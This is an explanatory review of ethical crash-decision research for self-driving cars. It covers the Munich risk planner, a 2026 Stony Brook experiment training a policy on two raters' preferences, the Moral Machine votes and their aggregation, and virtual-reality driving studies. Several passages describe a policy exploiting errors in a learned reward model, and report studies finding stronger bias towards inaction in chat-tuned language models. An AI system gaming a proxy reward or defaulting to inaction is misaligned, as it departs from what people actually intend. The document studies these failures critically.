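Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, of the Technical University of Munich, turned the idea into working software in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). At every time step, their planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each poses to every nearby road user. Risk is again probability times harm. The harm estimate uses American crash data and depends on speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It leaves out age and gender, so the planner cannot target young men.

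The planner first discards any path above a maximum acceptable risk, as long as a safer one exists. A car might therefore stay behind a cyclist instead of overtaking. It then compares the remaining paths by comfort, progress and a risk cost:

J = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

J_B is the average risk to everyone, and J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. J_M reflects the worst harm that anybody could suffer, however unlikely. J_R discounts the risk to people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The weights w determine how much each principle counts.

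These principles can conflict. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 6 and the passenger a risk of 0, while another gives each of them 4. The first path has a lower average risk, 3 against 4, but a larger difference between the two people, 6 against 0. If the average and the difference count equally and the other terms drop out, the first path scores 9 and the second scores 4. The car takes the second path because its score is lower, so the two people share the risk evenly but bear more of it in total. A published comment on the planner made a similar complaint that its principles may oppose each other, as Tolksdorf and colleagues describe in the 2026 paper discussed below.

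Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" version that minimised only its own car's risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, their planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk and left the car's own risk about the same. The simulated collisions gave weaker support, since there were few to compare and total harm to other road users was similar under both planners. The researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They weighted the principles equally as an example and said that a social consensus should set the real weights. TUM (2023) announced that road tests with its research vehicle EDGAR would follow.

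The Munich planner includes everybody's risk, but Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise it for estimating all risks from the automated car's viewpoint. When the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its estimate that the gap is safe may be correct, but the other driver doesn't know that. Their own planner gives equal weight to the car's estimate and to a guess at what the others can predict. In 683 simulated scenarios, the risk to its own car was 7.5% to 8.7% higher than with a version that used only the car's viewpoint, and the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4% to 22.3% lower. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and these figures come from the same kind of risk score that the planner was built to minimise.

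Neither planner learns its values from what happens on the road. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) comes closer to Phase 2 by using reinforcement learning. Its system has to maximise a reward for ordinary driving goals while keeping the total risk it imposes on all road users below a limit. Because dangerous moments are rare in real traffic data, the training replays them more often. The system learns within a boundary, as Goodall wanted, but a risk formula based on the Munich planner does the scoring, which he had assigned to people.

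By 2026, researchers had built the technical part of Phase 1 without the agreement that was supposed to come with it. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) write that a robust ethical framework for these decisions has yet to be developed. Waymo doesn't disclose what rules its cars follow for such decisions. Phase 3 has no counterpart in these planners. Engineers can inspect the costs in the Munich software, but Li and Okhrin's network produces only a target position, a speed and a planning time, without reasons. Phase 2 exists in part, as laboratory work. A 2026 experiment trained software on human preferences about crashes, whereas Li and Okhrin used no human judges.

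## A 2026 experiment in teaching crash choices from human preferences

The experiment on human preferences comes from Stony Brook University in New York State, where a student team has worked on automotive ethics since 2020, according to the university's *Programming Morality*. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked two people to compare possible responses to a crash, then trained software on their choices. The two people's task was close to the one Goodall gave his scorers in Phase 2. The trained software disagreed with a simple casualty-minimising rule in more than half of the test cases, and the researchers concluded that it had learned how people really judge such cases. But a faulty reward model could produce much the same result, and several details of the experiment make that explanation more likely.

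### Two hundred written collisions

The Ethical Decision Head is a component that would sit on top of a car's normal driving software. It would take over only when braking could no longer prevent a collision, and then choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. So far it exists only as a laboratory model.

The team wrote 200 collision scenarios and turned each into 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its lane position, how many passengers it carries and how many pedestrians are in each of the three directions. The driving simulator CARLA could supply the same kinds of numbers, so a later version could run there. They used 160 scenarios for training and kept the other 40 for testing.

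Each scenario specifies how many pedestrians each action would hit, as a trolley case does. None of these collisions took place, even in simulation. The software therefore learned from people's judgements of described cases, not from actual crashes.

To mark the software's answers, the researchers wrote a codebook of rules that gives every scenario a correct answer. The "utilitarian" answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, without counting passengers. This was swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The "Kantian" answer is always to stay on course, on the grounds that a car which swerves into somebody uses that person as a means of saving others. Graders tried out the rules on the scenarios, and the team revised the codebook wherever the graders disagreed.

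Two other people, recruited from a college population, provided the preferences. Neither had formally studied either theory. They picked the more ethically appropriate trajectory from each pair. The software trained on these choices, but the researchers scored it against the codebook.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Most people would struggle to say how many points a swerve deserves, but they can usually say which of two swerves was worse. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts such comparisons into scores. Chess ratings work on the same principle. If options A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that somebody prefers A is

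P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a car is heading for two pedestrians, and a third is standing to the left. The preference model, which engineers also call a reward model, gives staying on course a score of 1.2 and swerving left a score of 0.4. The formula converts this gap of 0.8 into a 69% chance that a rater will prefer staying on course. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give about 95%.

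The scores start out more or less arbitrary, and training corrects them. For each comparison, the computer calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chooses staying on course, which the model rated more likely, the loss is 0.37. If the rater chooses the swerve, the loss is 1.17. The computer then adjusts the model to reduce the total loss, so choices the model rated unlikely change the scores most.

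Predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to both scores would change no prediction, so a score of 1.2 does not measure how good an action is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a reward model as a proxy inferred from comparisons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such a proxy to train software on comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, made by raters who did not need to understand the algorithm.

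The model assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways this assumption fails. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Raters may also disagree. If one rater always protects the passenger and another always protects the pedestrian, and the developer pools their choices, each option wins half the time and the model gives both the same score, as it would if the raters had tossed coins.

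### Training the policy

The reward combines a fixed part with the learned one:

R = 0.3 · R_base + 0.7 · R_learned

R_base contains basic safety constraints, and R_learned is the reward model's score. In the example with three pedestrians, the gap of 0.8 in favour of staying on course adds 0.56 to that choice's total. Leaving aside a step that rescales the learned scores, R_base would have to favour the swerve by more than 1.87 points for swerving to score higher overall. An optional third term, off by default, added explicit penalties for casualties or for swerving into pedestrians.

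The policy is a separate neural network that reads the 40 numbers and gives each action a probability. The team trained it with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. Another network predicts the reward in each scenario. If an action brings a higher reward than predicted, training makes that action more likely, with a cap that discourages abrupt changes. Training ran for two million decisions, an average of 12,500 for each of the 160 training scenarios. During testing, the policy always took the action it had given the highest probability.

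### How well it matched the codebook

After training on the raters' preferences, the policy gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of 40 test cases (42.5%). Some very simple methods would have done at least as well.

| Method | Match with the utilitarian labels |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on human preferences | 42.5% of the 40 test cases |
| Same policy training without human feedback | 90.3% at its peak |
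| Always swerve left | 50% of all 200 cases |
| Always stay on course | 30% of all 200 cases |
| Always swerve right | 20% of all 200 cases |
| Pick the direction with the fewest pedestrians | 100%, apart from ties |

Forty cases are too few for a precise comparison. A 95% confidence interval around 42.5% runs from about 29% to 58%, so the policy may have been no better than random guessing, which would average 33%, or it may have been slightly better than always swerving left. The mix of correct answers in the test set may also differ from the mix across all 200 scenarios.

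The researchers then removed the human feedback and trained the policy directly on a reward from the scenario. Its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. That figure is the highest point on a training curve and does not correspond to a whole number of the 40 test cases, so it is not directly comparable with 42.5%. The equivalent curve with human feedback levelled off near 50%. This large gap suggests that the policy training worked and that the problem came from the preferences or the reward model trained on them.

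The task without human feedback was easy, though, because the 40 input numbers include the pedestrian count in each direction, and the correct answer is the direction with the lowest count. One line of ordinary code could find that direction, which is why the last row of the table shows 100%.

In the Kantian condition, the same answer was correct every time, and the policy learned to give it. Mbrice and colleagues present this as a check that their training process was stable and say it is not evidence of Kantian reasoning. The check is weak, because a policy that had broken down and gave the same answer to everything could still get a perfect score.

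The condition is also an odd version of Kant's ethics. The codebook would require a car heading for five people to stay on course even if the next lane were empty. Kant's prohibition on using people as means doesn't justify this, since swerving into an empty lane uses nobody. The experiment's optional penalty for the Kantian case applies only when the car swerves into a pedestrian.

### Matching the raters and matching a theory

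Mbrice and colleagues report that in about half of the scenarios the policy chose self-sacrifice, which the raters had favoured, over minimising casualties. They conclude that the model "learned human ethics as humans practice it". On this reading, the low score is a sign of success, because software that accurately learned people's preferences would depart from the codebook wherever people do.

The 42.5% measures only how well the software matched an ethical theory, and it could match its raters without matching the theory. The researchers could have tested how well it matched the raters by holding back some of their comparisons and checking how many the reward model predicted. They do not report such a test or say how often the raters preferred the action with the fewest casualties.

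If the raters had preferred that action in 45 of 100 held-back pairs, and the reward model had predicted 85 of their 100 choices, the researchers' interpretation would be well supported. If the raters had preferred it in 90 pairs and the model had predicted only 50 of their choices, the raters' choices would have been largely utilitarian, but the reward model would have failed to learn from them. A policy score of 42.5% is compatible with either case.

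The policy trained on human feedback never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, although that was the correct answer in 100 of them. This limits its accuracy to 50% and could explain nearly all of the departures that the researchers attribute to self-sacrifice.

The policy never swerved left, but it did sometimes swerve right. If the test set had the same mix as the full set, staying on course was correct in 12 cases, swerving left in 20 and swerving right in 8. At least five of the policy's 17 correct answers must therefore have been swerves to the right. A rater who dislikes swerving, or who admires sacrifice, has no obvious reason to accept swerving right but never left. Perhaps the raters thought of the left as the oncoming lane, but Mbrice and colleagues do not suggest this.

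The researchers could swap left and right in every scenario and run the policy again to help determine whether it had learned a preference about people. If it had, its swerves would change sides along with the pedestrians. A policy that never goes left would fail in every scenario where it had originally swerved right.

Self-sacrifice also fits badly with how the researchers marked the answers. Because the utilitarian labels exclude passengers, a car that killed its own passenger to spare every pedestrian would get full marks. Except in ties, a wrong answer means the car hit more pedestrians than it had to, which raters moved by heroism are unlikely to have rewarded.

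The researchers' own account is not consistent either. Their discussion section denies that model failure caused the behaviour, but one graph's caption refers to "reward model overfitting to human preference noise". The graph shows the learned reward levelling off while the score for avoiding casualties keeps falling. A model that accurately learned the preferences of raters who disagreed with the codebook could produce the same curves. But if the model did overfit to noise, the software learned random variation in the data, which is not human ethics in any useful sense.

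### Why two raters are a problem

Some noise is unavoidable when people make hard moral choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels are judgements made under particular instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable raters may disagree.

A single rater may also answer the same question differently at different times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When almost everybody agreed about a pair, people nearly always gave the same answer again. On controversial pairs they departed from their own usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on average, especially when they found the choice difficult. Even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would have been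 wrong that often on those pairs. When the researchers fitted models to the same person's answers from different sessions, the models also made significantly different predictions. Kidney allocation is a different task from crash choices, but both require people to weigh one person's harm against another's.

With so few raters, a reward model can fit this noise as if it were firm preference. Suppose a rater compares two trajectories once and picks staying on course. The loss on that comparison is 0.37 when the score gap is 0.8 and less than 0.01 when the gap is 5. Training therefore keeps widening the gap until the model assigns that choice a probability above 99%, based on a single answer that the rater might have reversed the next day. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this drift towards certainty as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward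 models. Mbrice and colleagues had met the problem during development and, to reduce overfitting, updated the reward model every 50 rounds of policy training instead of every 10.

Training then pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, even where the reward model is wrong. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a text generator that can produce three answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives 60% of the weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the worst answer, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The model would look reliable in most checks, because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the worst answer comes up only 2% of the time. But a generator trained to maximise the reward will produce the worst answer. The crash policy had thousands of attempts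 at each training scenario, which gave it many chances to find similar errors.

Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters are a minimal sample and that their findings describe this pair's preferences, not humanity's. By contrast, the Moral Machine website gathered millions of such decisions, according to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*. More raters would average out personal quirks, but not a bias that most of them shared.

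### Omission bias

Mbrice and colleagues think their raters had omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives the example of parents who hesitate to vaccinate a child. The disease is far more dangerous than the vaccine, but an injury from the vaccine would result from something they did.

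The effect is real on average, though its size is uncertain. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples and found a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger when people judged wrongness or blame than when they made decisions. There were few studies, and some tests indicated that journals had favoured positive results.

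Preference training can carry this bias directly into a car's behaviour and turn a moderate human leaning into a fixed rule. In the example with two pedestrians ahead and one to the left, suppose raters prefer staying on course in 69% of comparisons because they are reluctant to steer into anybody. The reward model learns to score staying 0.8 higher than swerving. If the fixed part of the reward doesn't outweigh this gap, a policy that learns to maximise the reward will stay on course every time, even though raters preferred swerving in almost a third of comparisons.

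It is harder to establish whether the two raters at Stony Brook had this leaning, but *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) makes it plausible. In two experiments with 1,638 people, participants tended to regard staying in the lane and making an emergency stop as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise expected harm. However, the Ethical Decision Head could not brake, so its raters never had that option.

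Other research suggests that people care less about what the car does by default than about who gets hurt. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, researchers had participants choose between a passenger's life and a pedestrian's, then reversed which of them would die if the car stayed on course. About a quarter of participants sacrificed the pedestrian in both versions. The largest change in any group was from 38.1% to 29.1%, much smaller than a strong omission bias should have produced.

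The raters may well have admired self-sacrifice, too. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* summarises experiments by Frank and colleagues in which most people would sacrifice the passenger for a pedestrian, even when they imagined being the passenger. But when the numbers on each side varied, participants preferred to sacrifice one person to save many. Raters like these would often have agreed with the casualty-minimising labels. Mbrice and colleagues also explain the same result by both a preference for sacrifice and a reluctance to act, but these would often favour opposite choices, because sacrificing the passenger usually requires a swerve.

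### Separating a dislike of acting from a moral view

The codebook makes it hard to tell why a rater prefers staying on course. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* discusses the same weakness in standard trolley cases, where the utilitarian choice always requires action, so anyone reluctant to act looks like a deontologist. In the Stony Brook scenarios, the utilitarian answer requires a swerve in 140 of 200 cases, and the Kantian answer never requires one.

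*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in tests of language models by using pairs of questions. In one example, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. The first question asks whether to tell the friend to do it. The second says the friend is about to do it and asks whether to stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes and then no, and someone who thinks it should live will do the reverse. Answering no both times means choosing inaction whatever happens to the deer.

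The same method would work for crashes. In one scenario, the car is heading for two pedestrians and could swerve left into one. In the other, it is heading for one pedestrian and could swerve left into two. A rater who wants to minimise casualties will swerve only in the first scenario. A rater who stays on course in both prefers inaction to saving more people.

Even this test would not prove that the rater is biased. Keeling's view that killing differs morally from letting die could justify staying on course in both scenarios. Many deontologists would defend that preference as a matter of principle, though a utilitarian would call it an error. Developers would have to decide who is right before correcting the raters' answers, and collecting more comparisons can't settle that question.

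Lee and colleagues found that language models chose inaction in both versions of 218 paired scenarios in 6.3% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. Larger models within a family generally did this less. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but showed a different fault, choosing action in both versions 22.7% of the time.

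Research on language models offers some independent evidence that training on human approval can produce a bias towards inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative American sample and found stronger omission bias in the models. The study also compared versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version tuned as a chatbot had a strong omission bias, whereas the version without this tuning did not.

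This result supports Mbrice and colleagues' general worry, but it doesn't show that raters' omission bias was the cause. Chatbot tuning also includes the company's ideas of good behaviour, and a model that has learned to be cautious may favour inaction for that reason. Maier advises testing models for inconsistent answers, because ratings of how good an answer seems do not reliably reveal such biases.

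### What would change with real crashes

Recordings of real crashes would not be enough to train the Ethical Decision Head, because the Bradley-Terry model learns from comparisons. Raters would have to compare each real crash with a simulated alternative, and the pedestrian counts, which are given as facts in the written scenarios, would become probabilities.

Knowing how the crash ended could also distort the raters' choices. In their second experiment, Meder and colleagues asked people to judge an automated car after it hit somebody. A bad outcome affected judgements of swerving more than judgements of staying in the lane. If raters compared real crashes in this way, an unlucky swerve would lose more support than an equally unlucky choice to stay. The policy could then learn to stay in its lane even where swerving was the better choice given the odds.

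## The Moral Machine and attempts to learn from its votes

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened the Moral Machine, a website that put crash dilemmas to millions of people. They aimed to find out what a whole society wants from its cars, which two raters cannot show. Some of the researchers then worked with computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University to turn the answers into software that could choose between victims in a split second.

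### Thirteen dilemmas at a time

In one dilemma on the Moral Machine website, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. Users click on the outcome they prefer. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories. More than two million people took part, according to Vice's *Driverless cars spare young people over old in a car accident*.

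A computer generated the dilemmas in sessions of 13. Each dilemma involved two groups of one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that included babies, doctors, athletes, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. One dilemma in each session was entirely random. The other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, men against women, fit against unfit, and high status against low. The computer also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This kept a preference for children, for example, from being confused with a preference for people who obey the signal. About 26 million dilemmas were possible, so hardly anybody would have seen the same one twice.

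The researchers measured each preference by comparing how often users spared characters with a given trait and characters with its opposite. Users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the elderly, the gap that would result if they chose the younger group about three times in four. This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with those for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. Users had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people.

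Nearly half a million users filled in a survey about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these made much difference to their choices, and no group reversed a preference. For example, women favoured sparing women more strongly than men did, but men favoured it too.

Preferences varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar preferences. The Western group contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern group included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group consisted of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern group also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and strongly preferred to spare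 women and fit people. All three groups had a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for sparing people who were crossing legally.

Some of these differences correlate with economic conditions. Users in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and users in countries with more economic inequality distinguished more between rich and poor characters. The researchers suggest that regular encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, a car that learned from those votes would reproduce the inequality when choosing whom to hit.

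### From votes to a decision

Awad and colleagues presented their results as material for a public debate. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used an earlier part of the data to automate the choice. They reason that philosophers have not agreed on the correct principles, so a machine can follow society's aggregated opinion instead. Their software would act only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle what to do.

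The method has four steps. The first is to collect comparisons, and the Moral Machine supplied 18,254,285 of them from 1,303,778 voters.

The second step fits a separate preference model to each voter. The software describes each outcome by 23 numbers, called features: how many characters of each of the 20 types are involved, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. A voter's model has a weight for each feature. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding up the results gives the outcome a score, and the probability that the voter prefers outcome A to outcome B is

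P(A preferred to B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It gives 50% for equal scores and about 84% for a gap of 1. The Bradley-Terry model that the Stony Brook team used is similar but has a slightly different curve. For each voter, the computer searches for the weights that make that voter's actual answers most probable.

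A car could not run 1.3 million models in an emergency, so in the third step the developer averages all the voters' weights into one summary model beforehand.

In the fourth step, the car scores the available outcomes with the summary model and picks the one with the highest score. It doesn't need to hold an election. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in this kind of model, the top-scoring outcome wins or ties under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in somebody's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, including choosing the option with the most first places.

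### Three voters and two options

Suppose a car can either stay on course and kill two pedestrians or swerve and kill its one passenger. In this invented example, each voter has only two weights, one for every death and an extra one for a passenger's death. Voter A's weights are −0.5 per death and −0.8 extra for a passenger, so A's score for swerving is −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3.

| | Weight per death | Extra weight for a passenger | Score for staying | Score for swerving | Preference |
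|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.3 | Stay, by 0.3 |
| Voter B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −1.0 | Stay, by 0.2 |
| Voter C | −1.5 | −0.1 | −3.0 | −1.6 | Swerve, by 1.4 |
| Summary model | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.6 | −1.3 | Swerve, by 0.3 |

The car swerves, although two of the three voters would rather it stayed on course. The theorem about voting rules doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after the averaging has produced a single model.

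Voter C prevails because of the wide gap between C's two scores. In this model, the gap measures how predictable a voter is, not how strongly the voter feels. The formula gives a 92% chance that C will choose to swerve, and only a 62% chance that A will choose to stay. C may care deeply about saving the greater number, or may have clicked through the session using one simple rule. Voters who find the dilemmas difficult and sometimes change their minds have less influence on the average.

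The real models were also based on very little evidence about each person. Voters made about 14 comparisons on average, fewer than the 23 weights the computer had to set, so very different sets of weights could fit the same voter's answers equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues tested this step on artificial voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 features, the learned models picked the same winner as the true ones in 74.6% of cases after 30 comparisons per voter, and in 88.2% after 100. The researchers accept that 14 may be too few, and they cite later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters resemble one another.

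Their main result is that the summary model chose the same winner as a much slower calculation in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. The slower calculation averaged the predictions of the individual voters' models. (In the example above, it gives swerving 57% support, so the summary model would count as correct.) The test shows that compressing 1.3 million models into one loses little. It cannot show that the models represent the voters well, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would have chosen in each test case. It also doesn't measure whether the choices are morally right.

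The designers' choice of features also settled a moral question before any voter was consulted. None of the 23 features records whether the car would have to swerve, so the summary model cannot distinguish killing from letting die, a distinction that matters to Keeling and many deontologists. The website had recorded whether the car would swerve, and users slightly preferred that it stay on course, but the software did not use this information.

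### Choosing at the wheel

Moral Machine users looked at drawings of the road from above and took as long as they liked to decide. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues at Osnabrück University in Germany wanted choices from people who were driving. For *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), they put 105 people, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference, in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Obstacles emerged from fog, one in each lane, though sometimes one lane was empty. The obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. The driver could not brake and used arrow keys to choose a lane. Drivers had four seconds to decide in some trials and one second in others.

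The researchers then fitted a "value-of-life" model, which gives each type of obstacle a single number. The bigger the difference between two numbers, the more likely drivers are to save the obstacle with the higher one. With four seconds to decide, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. This gap of 0.64 means a 65% chance of saving the boy under the Bradley-Terry formula. Small extra terms allowed for a preference for one lane or for staying in the starting lane.

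To find out how much detail was necessary, the team compared this model with a more complicated one, which had a separate number for every pair of obstacles, and a cruder one, which had one number for each broad category. They tested all three on choices they had left out of the fitting.

| Model | Numbers to fit | Correct predictions with 4 seconds | Correct predictions with 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
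| One value per pair of obstacles | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value per obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value per category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that simple value-of-life models approximate human moral decisions well and could be used in self-driving cars. But the crudest model, which gives a child and an adult the same value, performed better than the most complicated one and almost as well as the model with one value per obstacle, so most of the accuracy must come from easy choices, such as hitting an object to save a person.

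The study provides much less evidence about choices between people. In the four-second trials, the obstacle model gave men a slightly higher value than women, yet drivers who had to choose directly between a man and a woman hit the man in four of the five cases. The researchers acknowledge that five cases are too few to support any conclusion.

### Under pressure and at leisure

People made far more mistakes when they had to hurry. When one lane was empty, drivers with four seconds still hit the only obstacle 2.8% of the time, presumably by pressing the wrong key. Drivers with one second hit it 12% of the time. The range of the fitted values also shrank by half, so a person and a dustbin appeared closer in value to drivers. The mistakes may explain this whole change, since random errors make any preference look weaker.

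The 2017 study found that people were reluctant to change lanes only when they had four seconds, and mainly when the two obstacles were of similar value. Having less time did not produce this reluctance, although more drivers might have been expected to run out of time and stay in their starting lane. The omission bias that Mbrice and colleagues suspected in their raters may therefore need a little time to take effect.

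The Osnabrück group later directly compared choices made with and without time pressure. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, gave similar dilemmas to 85 people. Half wore a headset and had about four seconds to choose, while the other half sat at an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone saw some dilemmas as realistic scenes and others as text. A second experiment, with 93 people, compared having four seconds or slightly more to choose with having 1.2 to 1.6 seconds.

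Across all conditions, participants saved children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10% of the time. The researchers found no systematic difference between a four-second limit and unlimited time, although some of their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Participants without a limit mostly answered within about four seconds anyway. Only the shortest limits had a clear effect, weakening the preference for the young. People may have had no time to weigh the victims' ages, or they may not have seen who was in the road.

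Other dilemmas have produced much larger gaps between what people endorse and what they do. In an experiment by Francis and colleagues, which the 2017 study describes, about 10% of people who read about the footbridge version of the trolley problem endorsed pushing the man off, but up to 70% pushed him in virtual reality. The Osnabrück researchers suggest that people's choices in crash dilemmas are more stable because these dilemmas are closer to everyday life and do not deliberately set one moral theory against another.

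None of the drivers in the comparison had to risk their own life, so it leaves out the case where pressure might matter most. Surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues found that most people want self-driving cars to save the greater number, at least when they themselves are not the ones being sacrificed, but no one knows what the same people would do at the wheel.

These results give developers a reason to collect judgements from people who have time to think, as Goodall proposed in 2014. Records of drivers' split-second reactions would contain many more errors and, as far as these experiments show, no extra moral insight. Sütfeld and colleagues similarly conclude that software can be preferable to people when there is hardly any time to decide.

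### Who voted, and on what

The Moral Machine's users chose to take part, so they may not resemble the populations of their countries. Awad and colleagues concede this and advise policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive. They defend the sample by noting that the country groups match cultural maps from earlier research, and that their users probably resemble the tech-savvy people who will buy self-driving cars first. The match with earlier research is reassuring about the broad pattern, but the point about early buyers is weaker because a car's choices also affect pedestrians who would never buy one.

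Another problem is that averaging gives countries with more respondents more influence, because Noothigattu and colleagues count every voter equally. Among the countries that Awad and colleagues grouped, one had 448,125 respondents and another had 101, so the first would have more than 4,000 times the influence of the second in a plain average. A developer could correct the proportions or build a summary model for each country, but with separate models the same car might choose a different victim after crossing a border.

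Voters may also have been badly informed or careless. Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging to cancel much of this noise. They also describe a project that used the same method with better voters. A Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, had to decide which organisations should receive donated food, so the researchers asked a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered as many as 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Unlike casual visitors to a website, these voters knew the problem from experience and would live with the results. It is hard to think of an equivalent group for fatal crashes, though road-injury survivors and emergency doctors might come close.

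Critics also object that the dilemmas were too certain, because every character was exactly what they appeared to be and every death was guaranteed. Awad and colleagues agree that this was unrealistic but say it kept the project manageable. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, think the fault is easy to correct. Researchers could ask people about a case in which pulling the switch has only an 80% chance of diverting the trolley, or one in which the person who decides will be legally liable.

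That would work for future votes, but the existing ones cannot simply be combined with probabilities. Sütfeld and colleagues ask whether a car should almost certainly kill a dog or take a 5% risk of injuring a person. If everyone would rather hit a dog than a person, a model trained on their votes learns that they agree, but not how much worse the person's death would be. Noothigattu and colleagues make the same point about hospital patients: if people prefer to save a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient's life is worth nine times as much. Goodall's severity formula needs this kind of ratio, which the votes do not provide.

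### Preferences that a car may not be allowed to follow

German ethics rules prohibit choosing victims by age or other personal features, which rules out acting on the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the Moral Machine data. Awad and colleagues do not think policymakers have to follow public opinion on this, but they warn that a government that refuses to favour children will have to explain why and should expect a strong backlash when a self-driving car kills a child.

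Noothigattu and colleagues accept that using gender or profession to decide who lives is contentious. Their design allows for legal principles, with the vote deciding only what the law leaves open. A developer who wanted to comply with the German rule could replace "girl", "old man" and "female doctor" with "person" before fitting the models. The relabeled votes would show a preference for saving humans over pets and more people over fewer, but a developer would hardly need a global survey to choose those rules. The votes would be more useful for trade-offs such as two jaywalkers against one law-abiding passenger, where a committee might struggle to agree on a rule.

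*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that excluding a trait is itself a moral decision, using the example of race and ethnicity, which the Moral Machine never included. Leaving them out makes the learned values a less accurate picture of people's preferences without giving those values an ethical justification of their own. The paper also notes that Noothigattu and colleagues call their system's decisions "credible", which does not mean the decisions are ethical.

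The best reply available to Noothigattu and colleagues is that combining many people's views could cancel out their individual moral mistakes, so the group might judge better than any one member. They quote this suggestion from earlier work by Conitzer and colleagues. But it depends on people making different mistakes. If voters in unequal societies share a bias against homeless people, the average will contain it too.

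### Basl and Behrends on training for the wrong case

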